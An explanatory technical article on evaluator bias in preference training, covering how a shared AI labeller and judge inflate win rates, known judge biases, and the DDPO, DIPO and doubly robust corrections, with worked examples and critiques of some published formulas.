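# Evaluator bias in preference optimisation when the judge also supplied the training labels

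## How one language model can label the training data and score the result

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair marked, and adjust the model to make answers like the marked ones more likely. People did the marking at first, but now another language model often does it because its labels are cheap and quick. Developers then want to know whether the training worked, but open-ended tasks such as conversation or summarising have no answer key, so they often use a language model to judge the results too. The judge compares the trained model's answer with one from another source and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which it picks the trained model's answer, with ties usually counting as half.

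The same language model can label the preference data used for training and then judge the trained model's outputs. A high win rate then shows that the trained model produces outputs its labeller rates highly, but not whether people would rate them as highly. Evaluator bias is the difference between the win rate from the model judge and the win rate human judges would give.

### One run from prompt to win rate

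*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tests whether choosing carefully which pairs to label helps, and finds that it mostly does not. Some of its runs also show every role in the pipeline.

The researchers began with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on good answers. They kept one copy of the fine-tuned model fixed as the reference policy and trained another copy, the policy, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference. In each round, the policy wrote several answers to each prompt, and the researchers formed pairs from them. A model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the labeller, marked the better answer in each pair. The prompt, the two answers and the mark together form a preference pair. The researchers updated the policy on these preference pairs and used the updated policy in the next round. To measure the result, they compared the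 policy's answers with the reference policy's, using the GPT-5 family again as the judge that picked the winners. It was a shared judge because it had also supplied the training labels.

Other runs divide the work differently. In the original recipe for this kind of training, the reference policy writes all the pairs in advance and people label them once. The labeller may also have a role before any preference pairs exist. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of Japanese and English models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the reasoning and most of the answers for the first fine-tuning stage. It then graded them on five criteria, and the developers kept only those with full marks on all five. A policy trained on such data already writes somewhat like its grader when preference training begins.

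The answers a model's outputs are compared against also vary, and a win rate means little unless the reader knows what they are. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from the reference policy in one task and summaries from the test data in another. Against those summaries, the untrained starting model won 48% of the time with nearly deterministic sampling and 30% with more random sampling, so a 50% win rate does not always mean no improvement over the starting model.

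### What the labels do to the policy

To turn labels into training, most methods assume that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, called its reward, and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

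Equal rewards give 50%. A difference of 0.85 gives 70%, a figure that will come back below.

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the labels and then trains the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reward model. The best policy under that objective takes each answer's probability under the reference policy, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Read backwards, this expresses the reward through the two policies' probabilities. Substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

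$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy, $y_w$ the answer that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The quantity $h(y)$ stands in for the reward: it is high for an answer that the policy gives more often than the reference policy does. Each update makes $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely, with most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from its starting point. (Identity preference optimisation, or IPO, drops the hidden rewards and maximises the probability of beating the reference policy directly.)

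The labeller affects this loss only by choosing which answer is $y_w$. If its choices follow a pattern unrelated to quality, the policy learns that pattern too.

### AI labels and AI verdicts

Using a model to label training data and using one to score results have separate origins. An early example of labelling is *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which a "feedback model" answers multiple-choice questions about which reply is less harmful. Its answers replace crowdworkers' harmlessness labels, while people still label helpfulness and the rest of the pipeline is unchanged.

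In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of what they called "LLM-as-a-judge", the use of a language model to evaluate answers. The judge can compare two answers, grade a single answer, or grade with a reference solution. GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other, and this result did much to make the practice respectable.

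The same study lists the ways in which judges went wrong. All the figures are for models of 2023, so the list has aged better than the numbers:

- Position bias: when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 stuck to its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and count a contradiction as a tie.
- Verbosity bias: the researchers padded lists with a reworded copy of their own items. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, GPT-4 in 9%.
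- Self-enhancement bias: compared with human verdicts, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher and Claude-v1 gave its own 25% more. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers concluded that they had too little data to settle whether the effect was real.
- Weak grading of mathematics: GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, some of them to problems it could solve when asked directly. With a reference solution in the prompt it failed in 3.

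When a judge has 80% agreement, the bias in its results depends largely on whether the other 20% of its verdicts are random errors or reflect a consistent preference. A judge that flipped 40% of its verdicts purely by chance would report a true win rate of 75% as 55%, which understates the policy, but it would still report 50% for two equally good models. Only a consistent preference would make it systematically favour one of them.

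### Label bias, self-preference, leakage and overlap

**Label bias** is a systematic difference between an AI labeller's preferences and those of people. It can exist without any training and without a judge scoring its own text. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as flattery of the user. Three commercial models chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people, by majority vote of three on each pair, chose it about half the time. GPT-4o wrote both versions, so a model's preference for its own writing cannot explain the gap.

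**Self-preference** is a model's tendency to rate its own text above other text of equal quality. It can occur in a single comparison between two finished models, without any training. It requires the judge's own text to be among the answers, so the same model can label and judge without self-preference in the strict sense. In the runs by Oh and colleagues, for example, Qwen wrote everything that the GPT-5 models labelled and judged. When a labeller does see its own answers among the candidates, self-preference is one possible cause of label bias.

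In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues define **preference leakage** as the inflation of a trained model's score because its judge is related to the model that produced its training data. The judge and that model may be the same, one may descend from the other, or both may belong to one family. Leakage can occur without a labeller. In the main experiments, a large model writes answers, a small "student" model learns to imitate them, and the large model then judges the student. They also found weaker leakage when the related model had supplied only preference labels for DPO. Their definition compares a related judge with an unrelated one of similar ability, not with people, so if both judges share a preference that people lack, the measured leakage is zero even though both win rates are wrong.

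The **overlap of labeller and judge** means only that the same model did both jobs. If that model's preferences matched people's, its scores would give the human win rate and the overlap would do no harm. Researchers can also have a good reason for the overlap. In some runs, Xia and colleagues used one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for both jobs "to ensure consistency with the data generation process". Switching to a different judge would not remove any label bias from the policy, which has already learned from the labels.

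### How the gap can grow during training

Xia and colleagues write the bias of a judged win rate as an average over prompts, with one answer from the policy and one from the reference policy:

$$\text{Bias}(\pi) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Z} - Z\big]$$

$\hat{Z}$ is 1 if the AI judge prefers the policy's answer and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is defined the same way for a human judge. The average is over answers the policy produces, so changing the policy changes the bias even if the judge stays the same.

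In an invented example, some answers end with a cheerful offer of further help and others do not. People are indifferent to the offer, but when only one of two answers has it, the labeller picks that answer 70% of the time. At the start, the policy and the reference policy both include the offer in half of their answers, so a shared judge gives the policy a win rate of 50%, as people would. Training then raises the share of the policy's answers with the offer to 90% and changes nothing else about them, while the reference policy stays at 50%.

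| Which answer has the offer | Share of prompts | Judge picks the policy | People pick the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the policy's | 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% | 70% | 50% |
| Only the reference policy's | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% | 30% | 50% |
| Both or neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All prompts | 100% | **58%** | **50%** |

The evaluator bias has risen from zero to 8 points. The policy uses the offer 40 points more often than its opponent, and the judge's preference for the offer is 20 points above indifference (50%). Multiplying these two gaps gives the 8 points. If the preference were around 80%, as it is for flattery, the reported win rate would be 62%.

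A rise from 50% to 90% is plausible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.85, and the best policy for that reward uses the offer 90% of the time when $\beta$ is about 0.39. At $\beta = 0.1$, it uses the offer more than 99.9% of the time, although a real run may stop well before reaching that rate.

Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, used one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, both to label pairs of short Chinese essays for training and to judge the results. The judge had first chosen correctly on all 16 test pairs with known answers, but it preferred the shorter essay in 68% of the training pairs. DPO on 240 pairs, at $\beta = 0.1$, cut the policy's median essay from 237 characters to 75, although the prompt asked for about 300. A length check caught the problem before anyone computed a win rate. An earlier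 version, trained on 89 pairs and with a median of 151 characters, had won 83% of its comparisons under the same judge. The study shows a mild preference in the labels becoming a drastic one in the policy, but it is a single small study, with a tiny model and 24 comparisons per win rate, and it leaves open whether human readers share some of the preference for shorter essays.

When the judge is weak, the reported win rate can stop reflecting quality altogether. Oh and colleagues trained policies on labels from DeBERTa, a much smaller and older model, then used the same model to score them. Win rates often passed 90%, while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%.

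The judge in the worked example doesn't need to know who wrote each answer. It responds to a feature that is now more common in the policy's answers. Li and colleagues asked judges to identify text from their own students, and the judges did about as well as guessing. A simple trained classifier could tell three students apart with 82% accuracy, so their text did contain identifying features. Rewriting the answers to remove style or formatting reduced leakage, by up to about half, in the two pairs of models where it had been strong. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, reached a compatible result without any training. Nine models scored cover letters that they and two other models had written. Measurable features of the text explained almost exactly as much of the leftover variation in scores as the writer's identity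 did, which leaves little for a hidden "fingerprint" to explain.

A judge that had no part in producing the training data does not necessarily help either. If it also picks the cheerful offer 70% of the time, the result is also 58%. Such shared preferences seem common. The nine evaluators in the study by Pagan and colleagues often rewarded or penalised the same features unanimously. Shared factual errors have a similar effect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge inflates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same wrong answer, and that the inflation can be especially large for models from the judge's own provider.

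Choosing a judge from another company may add little independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared the errors of six leading models on preference pairs that had trusted labels. Errors correlated at 0.42 between judges from different providers and at 0.40 between judges from the same provider. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, but the small models were right on 66% of the pairs, against 89% for the leading ones.

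## Theory: identity preference optimisation and its corrections for biased AI labels

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the win rate, which developers usually measure after training, as the training objective. If the labeller's preferences differ from people's, they bias this objective by an amount that one can express as a formula and, with some human labels, estimate and subtract. Xia and colleagues do this in debiased IPO (DIPO) and correct the DPO loss in a similar way in debiased DPO (DDPO).

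### Win rate as the objective

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced IPO as one member of a family of objectives. Leaving out the prompt to keep the formulas short, let $p(y \succ y')$ be the probability that the labeller prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. Each member of the family has the form

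$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the opponent, which supplies the comparison answers and is often the reference policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they diverge.

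The function $\Psi$ sets how much a given preference probability is worth. If it is the log odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the optimum is the one that DPO aims for. Log odds have no ceiling, so raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% earns slightly more than raising one from 50% to 90%. IPO uses $\Psi(q) = q$, the identity function that gives the method its name, and the objective becomes the win rate against $\mu$ minus the penalty for drift. (Implicit Preference Optimization, a form of self-training, shares the abbreviation but is a different method.)

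Write $p(y \succ \mu)$ for the average probability that $y$ beats an answer from the opponent. With a fixed opponent this number works exactly like a reward, and the optimum has the same shape as in reinforcement learning from human feedback:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{C}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,p(y \succ \mu)/\beta}$$

This follows because dividing the objective by $\beta$ and collecting the logarithms gives $\log C - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) highlights the three separate inputs in this formula: the preferences, the opponent and the reference policy. Changing which answers go into the pairs can therefore change the resulting policy even if the labeller and the reference policy stay the same.

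### The squared loss and its margin

For any two answers, let $m$ measure how far the policy has shifted the odds between them:

$$m(y, y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

In the notation used earlier for DPO, $\beta m(y,y') = h(y) - h(y')$. Taking logarithms of the optimum for two answers and subtracting removes $C$, so at the optimum

$$m(y,y') = \frac{p(y \succ \mu) - p(y' \succ \mu)}{\beta}$$

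Training the policy to minimise its squared distance from this target would require $p(y \succ \mu)$, which is not observed. A dataset holds only single verdicts, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that these are enough. Let $I$ be 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost. The same policy minimises the average of $(m - I/\beta)^2$. The proof relies on $m$ being a difference, $a(y) - a(y')$, with $a = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. When both answers come from $\mu$, multiplying $m$ by the verdict $I$ or by the unknown difference in win probabilities gives the same average, $\mathbb{E}[(2p(y \succ \mu) - 1)\,a(y)]$.

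Each recorded pair can enter the loss in both orders, once as a win and once as a loss. Averaging the two, with $m$ short for $m(y_w,y_l)$, gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(m - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big)^2 + m^2\Big] = \Big(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{4\beta^2}$$

The last term is a constant, and dropping it leaves the loss that developers use:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(m(y_w, y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

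Training moves the odds towards the preferred answer until the shift reaches $1/(2\beta)$. If the shift is larger, training reduces it.

### Two answers, one always preferred

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The reference policy gives each with probability $\frac12$, and the labeller always prefers $y_1$. Against an opposing answer that is equally likely to be $y_1$ or $y_2$, $y_1$ wins with probability $\frac12 \cdot \frac12 + \frac12 \cdot 1 = \frac34$ and $y_2$ with probability $\frac14$. IPO's optimum therefore has $m = 1/(2\beta)$, and the policy gives $y_1$ with probability $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$.

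DPO's loss on the same pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, with slope $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The slope approaches zero as $m$ grows but never reaches it, so a larger $m$ always lowers the loss. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that always wins has an infinitely higher reward than the one it beats, and no finite penalty can outweigh that difference.

| Drift penalty $\beta$ | IPO's final probability of $y_1$ | DPO's limit |
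|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 100% |
| 1 | 62% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 100% |

Preferences this one-sided are common in preference datasets because most pairs are labelled only once. An answer that 80% of people would choose then looks as if it always wins. IPO also overreacts to a single label, but by a bounded amount. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues simulated 1,000 random verdicts from a labeller who was indifferent among 1,000 answers, so the right policy was uniform. At low values of $\beta$, DPO pushed the probabilities of answers that had lost every comparison as low as about $e^{-57}$, and raising $\beta$ did not keep its policy near the reference policy. IPO stayed near the uniform policy when $\beta$ was large, but it also failed at low values. None of their tests used language models.

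A bounded margin limits the damage from a biased labeller but does not remove it. In the previous section's example, the labeller picks the answer with a cheerful offer of further help 70% of the time, while people pick it half of the time. Against an opponent that includes the offer in half of its answers, the labeller therefore gives answers with the offer a 60% win rate and answers without it 40%. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's optimum uses the offer in 88% of answers, and a shared judge overstates the win rate by 7.6 points. DPO's optimum at the same $\beta$ uses it in more than 99.9% of answers, and the overstatement is 10 points. This comparison slightly favours IPO, since the same $\beta$ need not mean the same strength of penalty in both methods. At $\beta$ of about 0.024, IPO's optimum would use the offer as often as DPO's does here.

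### A factor of two in "Sampled IPO"

Xia and colleagues use the squared loss as a baseline under the name "Sampled IPO". In the notation above, they print it as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big((2Z-1)\, m(y^{(1)}, y^{(2)}) - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

The factor $2Z-1$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and only puts the preferred answer first. Xia and colleagues' margin is therefore $1/\beta$, twice the derived value of $1/(2\beta)$. A different definition of $\beta$ cannot explain the discrepancy, because their objective and closed-form optimum both match those of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. The choice of opponent cannot explain it either. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also uses the reference policy as the opponent and obtains $1/(2\beta)$, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the same margin for a general opponent.

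Doubling the margin has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In the two-answer example at $\beta = 1$, the policy would give $y_1$ 73% of the time instead of 62%. If the code follows the printed formula, the Sampled IPO baseline ran with half the stated drift penalty. DIPO does not use this loss, so the slip affects only the comparison.

### What the squared loss leaves out

The squared loss and the win rate have the same optimum, but away from it one can improve while the other worsens. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give the general argument in *Preference learning made easy*, starting from two requirements for a measure of a trained model. If the model and its opponent each give a single answer, the score must rise with the probability that the model's answer is preferred. The score must also weight each answer by how often the model produces it. They prove that only a win rate, or an average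 of some increasing function of the preference probability, meets both requirements.

DPO's loss and IPO's squared loss fail because they average over a fixed set of pairs. A policy can order those pairs better while shifting probability to bad answers that appear in none of them. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference. Both probabilities can therefore fall together, which leaves more probability for answers outside the pairs. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three answers and pairs drawn from only two of them, where infinitely many policies reach zero loss. Their uniqueness proof requires the pairs to cover every answer that the reference policy can give.

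Even at zero loss, the policy can still rank recorded pairs incorrectly, because IPO measures its margin from the reference policy's odds. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the trained policy still prefers the worse answer if the reference policy preferred it strongly enough. If the reference policy is 1,000 times as likely to give the worse answer, a margin of 5 (the value at $\beta = 0.1$) leaves the trained policy almost seven times as likely to give it.

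This seems to favour maximising the win rate directly, by generating fresh answers during training and judging them, as DIPO does. Zhang and Ranganath agree in principle but found such methods hard to optimise. In their experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, how well a run minimised its training loss predicted the final win rate better than the choice of $\Psi$ or $\beta$ did. They also relabelled all their training data with one judge model and measured win rates with the same judge. That is valid for their question, because the theorem treats whoever supplies the preferences as the standard, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a judge model shares people's preferences.

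### DDPO: subtracting the labeller's error from the loss

Suppose that developers have $N$ pairs with AI labels and a smaller set of $n$ pairs with human labels. DDPO begins with the ordinary DPO loss on the $N$ AI-labelled pairs. The AI labeller then marks the $n$ human-labelled pairs as well, so that each of these has two labels, $\hat{Z}$ from the AI and $Z$ from a person. Computing the loss on each such pair once with each label shows how much the AI label distorted it. DDPO subtracts the weighted average of these differences:

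$$\hat{L}_{\text{DDPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI pairs}} \ell(\hat{Z}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human pairs}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat{Z}_i) - \ell(Z_i)\big]$$

The weight $w_i$ matters when the two sets of answers come from different models. It is the probability of both answers in a pair under the model that generated the AI-labelled pairs, divided by their probability under the model that generated the human-labelled pairs. Pairs typical of the AI-labelled set therefore count for more. If the same model generated both sets, all weights are 1.

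*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) arrives at nearly the same loss for image generators, without the weights, and gives a two-line proof that it is unbiased. The proof rearranges the loss into the human-label loss on the human-labelled pairs, plus the AI-label loss on the large set, minus the AI-label loss on the human-labelled pairs. The last two terms have the same expected value, so they cancel on average however bad the AI labels are, leaving the loss that human labels would have given.

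In the example of the cheerful offer, let $u$ be the value of $\beta m$ when an answer with the offer is compared with one without it. The AI-label loss has slope $\sigma(u) - 0.7$, so it is minimised when the policy matches the labeller's 70% preference for the offer. The correction adds $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$ to the slope. The total slope, $\sigma(u) - 0.5$, is zero at $u = 0$, so the policy learns no preference for the offer.

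That holds on average over many labels, but with few labels the form of the correction can cause trouble. The bracket is zero where the AI and the person agree, but where they disagree the two logistic losses differ by exactly $\beta m$. The correction is therefore linear and keeps pushing towards the person's choice with constant force. Pham and colleagues write this as a changed target label. If people have labelled one pair in five and the AI wrongly gives one of those pairs a label of 1, the target for that pair becomes $1 + 5 \times (0 - 1) = -4$. A loss with a target of $-4$ has no minimum, so a flexible enough policy could keep lowering it forever on that one pair. This is the runaway log-ratio that IPO was meant to stop, but steeper. Early stopping can limit it, and so can having one set of parameters for all pairs.

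The correction also adds noise. When training starts, a human label contributes $\pm\frac12$ to the gradient along its pair's direction, which squares to $\frac14$. The correction contributes $\pm 1$ on a disagreement and nothing otherwise, so its average square is the disagreement rate. If AI and people disagree on more than roughly a quarter of the pairs, the corrected gradient is noisier than one from the $n$ human labels alone, even with unlimited AI labels. In the main DDPO experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels to simulate a poor labeller. By this estimate, the human-labelled fifth of the data would have given a less noisy gradient on its own, at least at first.

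Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, treat this problem in general. DDPO belongs to the family of prediction-powered inference (PPI), a way of estimating averages from many machine labels and a few trusted ones. Its losses have the form

$$L_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,\big(L_{\text{AI, large set}} - L_{\text{AI, human-labelled set}}\big)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the AI labels drop out, and $\lambda = 1$ gives plain PPI. A refinement called PPI++ picks the $\lambda$ that minimises the variance. Every choice is unbiased, since the bracket averages zero. Frankel and colleagues prove that, outside a special case of perfect correlation, the variance of all of them has a floor proportional to $1/n$, which no number of extra AI labels can lower. Their own method gives up unbiasedness and applies only a fraction of the correction. When AI labels are plentiful, the best fraction is

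$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the AI labels' bias in the gradient and $S$ is the noise in a human label that the AI label cannot predict. For the cheerful offer, with $B = 0.2$ and $S = 0.25$, 50 human labels of relevant pairs justify 89% of the correction and five justify 44%.

### DIPO: subtracting the judge's error from the win rate

DIPO corrects an estimated win rate instead of a loss on fixed pairs. At each training step, the policy generates one answer to each prompt in a batch and the reference policy generates two. The AI judge compares the policy's answer with both. The average of its preference probabilities is the direct estimate of the win rate, $\hat{P}_{\text{DM}}$, which includes all of the judge's evaluator bias.

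Measuring that bias, the average of $\hat{Z} - Z$ defined earlier, would take human labels for the new pairs. Nobody has them, because the policy has only just written its answers. DIPO therefore reuses the old human-labelled pairs and weights each by how likely it would be to arise now. With $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ for the model that wrote the human-labelled pairs, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{Bias}} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{Z}_i - Z_i)\;\frac{\pi(y^{(1)}_i)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{(2)}_i) - \pi(y^{(2)}_i)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{(1)}_i)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y^{(1)}_i)\,\pi_{\text{gen}}(y^{(2)}_i)}$$

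One product in the numerator assigns the first answer to the policy and the second to the reference policy, and the other does the reverse. If the reference policy generated the pairs, the fraction reduces to the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the first answer minus the same ratio for the second.

In the running example, training has raised the offer's frequency from 50% to 90%. The ratio is $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ for an answer with the offer and $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ for one without. Four human-labelled pairs might look like this:

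| First answer / second answer | AI picks | Person picks | $\hat{Z} - Z$ | Difference in ratios | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer / none | First | Second | +1 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| None / offer | Second | First | −1 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| Offer / none | Second | First | −1 | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| Offer / offer | First | Second | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1.6, and dividing by $2n = 8$ gives an estimated bias of 20 points. The estimator averages 8 points, which is the true bias. Half of all pairs have exactly one offer, the judge favours it by 20 points more than people do, and $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 1.6 / 2 = 0.08$. Four pairs are too few for a reliable estimate. If AI and human choices on a given pair are otherwise independent, the standard error is about 4 points with 100 pairs, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 1,500 pairs.

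When the policy equals the reference policy, the two products in the numerator are the same, so the bias term is zero whatever the labels. This is correct for any judge that ignores the order of the answers, because two identical models split their wins evenly under such a judge. But if the judge has a position bias towards the first answer, and the policy's answer always comes first in the prompt, $\hat{P}_{\text{DM}}$ is inflated from the start. The bias term is still zero because it treats both orders alike. DIPO therefore needs the usual remedy of querying the judge with the answers in both orders.

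DIPO clips extreme weights to a fixed range, subtracts the estimated bias from $\hat{P}_{\text{DM}}$, and takes a step that raises the corrected win rate minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty. It then generates new answers and repeats these steps. This requires far more computation than DDPO, which works from stored pairs.

Xia and colleagues also tried a variant, DIPO+, which adds a second win-rate estimate from the human-labelled data alone, giving $\hat{P}_{\text{DIPO}} + \lambda \hat{P}_{\text{Hum}}$ with $\lambda = 1$. They present it as inspired by PPI++. However, the term added in PPI++ averages zero, while the one added here averages the win rate, so the sum estimates twice the win rate. Unless $\beta$ is also doubled, DIPO+ trains with half of DIPO's effective drift penalty, which may account for part of any difference between the two methods.

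### What the theorems promise

For DDPO, Xia and colleagues bound the expected human reward that the policy loses compared with the best possible one:

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\left[\sqrt{\frac{V}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{V\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\|\hat{w} - w\|\right]\right)$$

$V$ measures the complexity of the set of policies that training can reach, $\nu$ is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree, and $\varepsilon$ is a lower bound on the reference policy's probabilities and on the weights. More AI labels shrink only the term with $N$. The term with $n$ comes from noise in the correction, and halving the disagreement rate shrinks it as much as doubling the number of human labels. The remaining term comes from errors in estimated weights and disappears when developers know which model wrote each pair and can compute that model's probabilities.

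The main result for DIPO concerns the win-rate estimate itself. As both datasets grow, with more AI-labelled than human-labelled data, its mean squared error falls below that of an estimate from the human labels alone. When AI labels vastly outnumber human ones, it reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve without assuming a particular form for the preferences. The trained policy's win rate, under human preferences, then falls short of the best achievable by at most

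$$O\!\left(\beta + \sqrt{V\Big(\frac1n + \frac1N\Big)} + V\Big(\frac1n + \frac1N\Big) + \Big\|\frac{\pi_{\text{gen}}}{\hat\pi_{\text{gen}}} - 1\Big\| \cdot \|\hat{g} - g\|\right)$$

The last term is the product of the error in the estimated probabilities of the human-labelled answers and the error in the AI judge's preference function $\hat{g}$ relative to people's, $g$. If the errors are 0.1 and 0.2, the product is 0.02. If either is zero, the term vanishes. On this account, even a badly biased judge does no lasting harm if developers know the exact probabilities with which the human-labelled answers were generated.

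### Doubly robust preference optimisation

The product of errors comes from an older idea in causal inference, which *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) had already applied to preference training. Its method, DRPO, estimates the win rate from a preference model, then corrects the estimate by adding the observed label minus the model's prediction, weighted by $\pi/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The estimate is "doubly robust", meaning it converges to the true win rate if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. DIPO has the same structure, with an AI judge as the preference model. The main differences are that DRPO needs only one labelled dataset, and that DIPO allows the human-labelled answers to come from a source other than the reference policy.

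Xu and colleagues tested the property on film reviews, with a policy whose true win rate was 68.1%. They spoiled the preference model by replacing its output with random numbers, and the reference policy by using a model without fine-tuning. With both spoiled, the error hardly fell beyond 800 samples. With only one spoiled, the error was much smaller once the sample was moderately large. With neither spoiled, it was very close to zero at 1,500 samples.

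They also derived bounds for DPO and for PPO, the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Next to those of Xia and colleagues, they show which errors would remain if data were unlimited (the bounds for PPO and DPO assume Bradley–Terry preferences):

| Method | Error that more data does not remove |
|---|---|
| PPO | Error in the reward model, plus a term in $\beta$ |
| DPO | Error in the reference policy, plus a term that vanishes as $\beta$ shrinks |
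| DDPO | Error in the weights × $\sqrt{\nu}$, divided by $\beta\varepsilon$ |
| DRPO | Error in the preference model × error in the reference policy, plus a term in $\beta$ |
| DIPO | Error in the AI judge × error in the generating model, plus a term in $\beta$ |

These are upper limits, and a method with a worse limit can still do better in practice. In Xu and colleagues' summarisation test, DRPO beat six variants of DPO in 57.5–90% of comparisons under a GPT-4o judge, and it beat IPO in 98.5%. A margin this large may reflect a poorly tuned IPO run more than a weakness of the method. On dialogue, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model performed only about as well as DPO.

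### Where the assumptions strain

**The gap between AI and human preferences.** DIPO's efficiency result requires $\|\hat{g} - g\|$ to shrink to zero as data accumulate. A judge with a constant bias toward cheerful offers does not meet this condition, however many labels developers collect. With a known generating model, the estimate would still be correct on average, but it would no longer be guaranteed to have the lowest variance. DDPO's bound has a related problem, because $\nu$ counts disagreements between individual labels. If people and the AI would each choose an answer 70% of the time, the AI is unbiased, yet two independent labels disagree 42% of the time, so $\nu$ cannot be small on contested pairs.

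**Overlap.** The bound for DDPO contains $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a floor under the reference policy's probability for every answer. There are about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so some must have a probability of at most about $10^{-470}$, which makes the bound too large to be useful, though it is true. DIPO needs only the much weaker condition that the ratios between policies stay within limits, and IPO's optimum satisfies it. Because $p(y \succ \mu)$ lies between 0 and 1, the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cannot exceed $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ but about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Reducing $\beta$ therefore loosens the limit on the ratio, even though it improves the regret bound.

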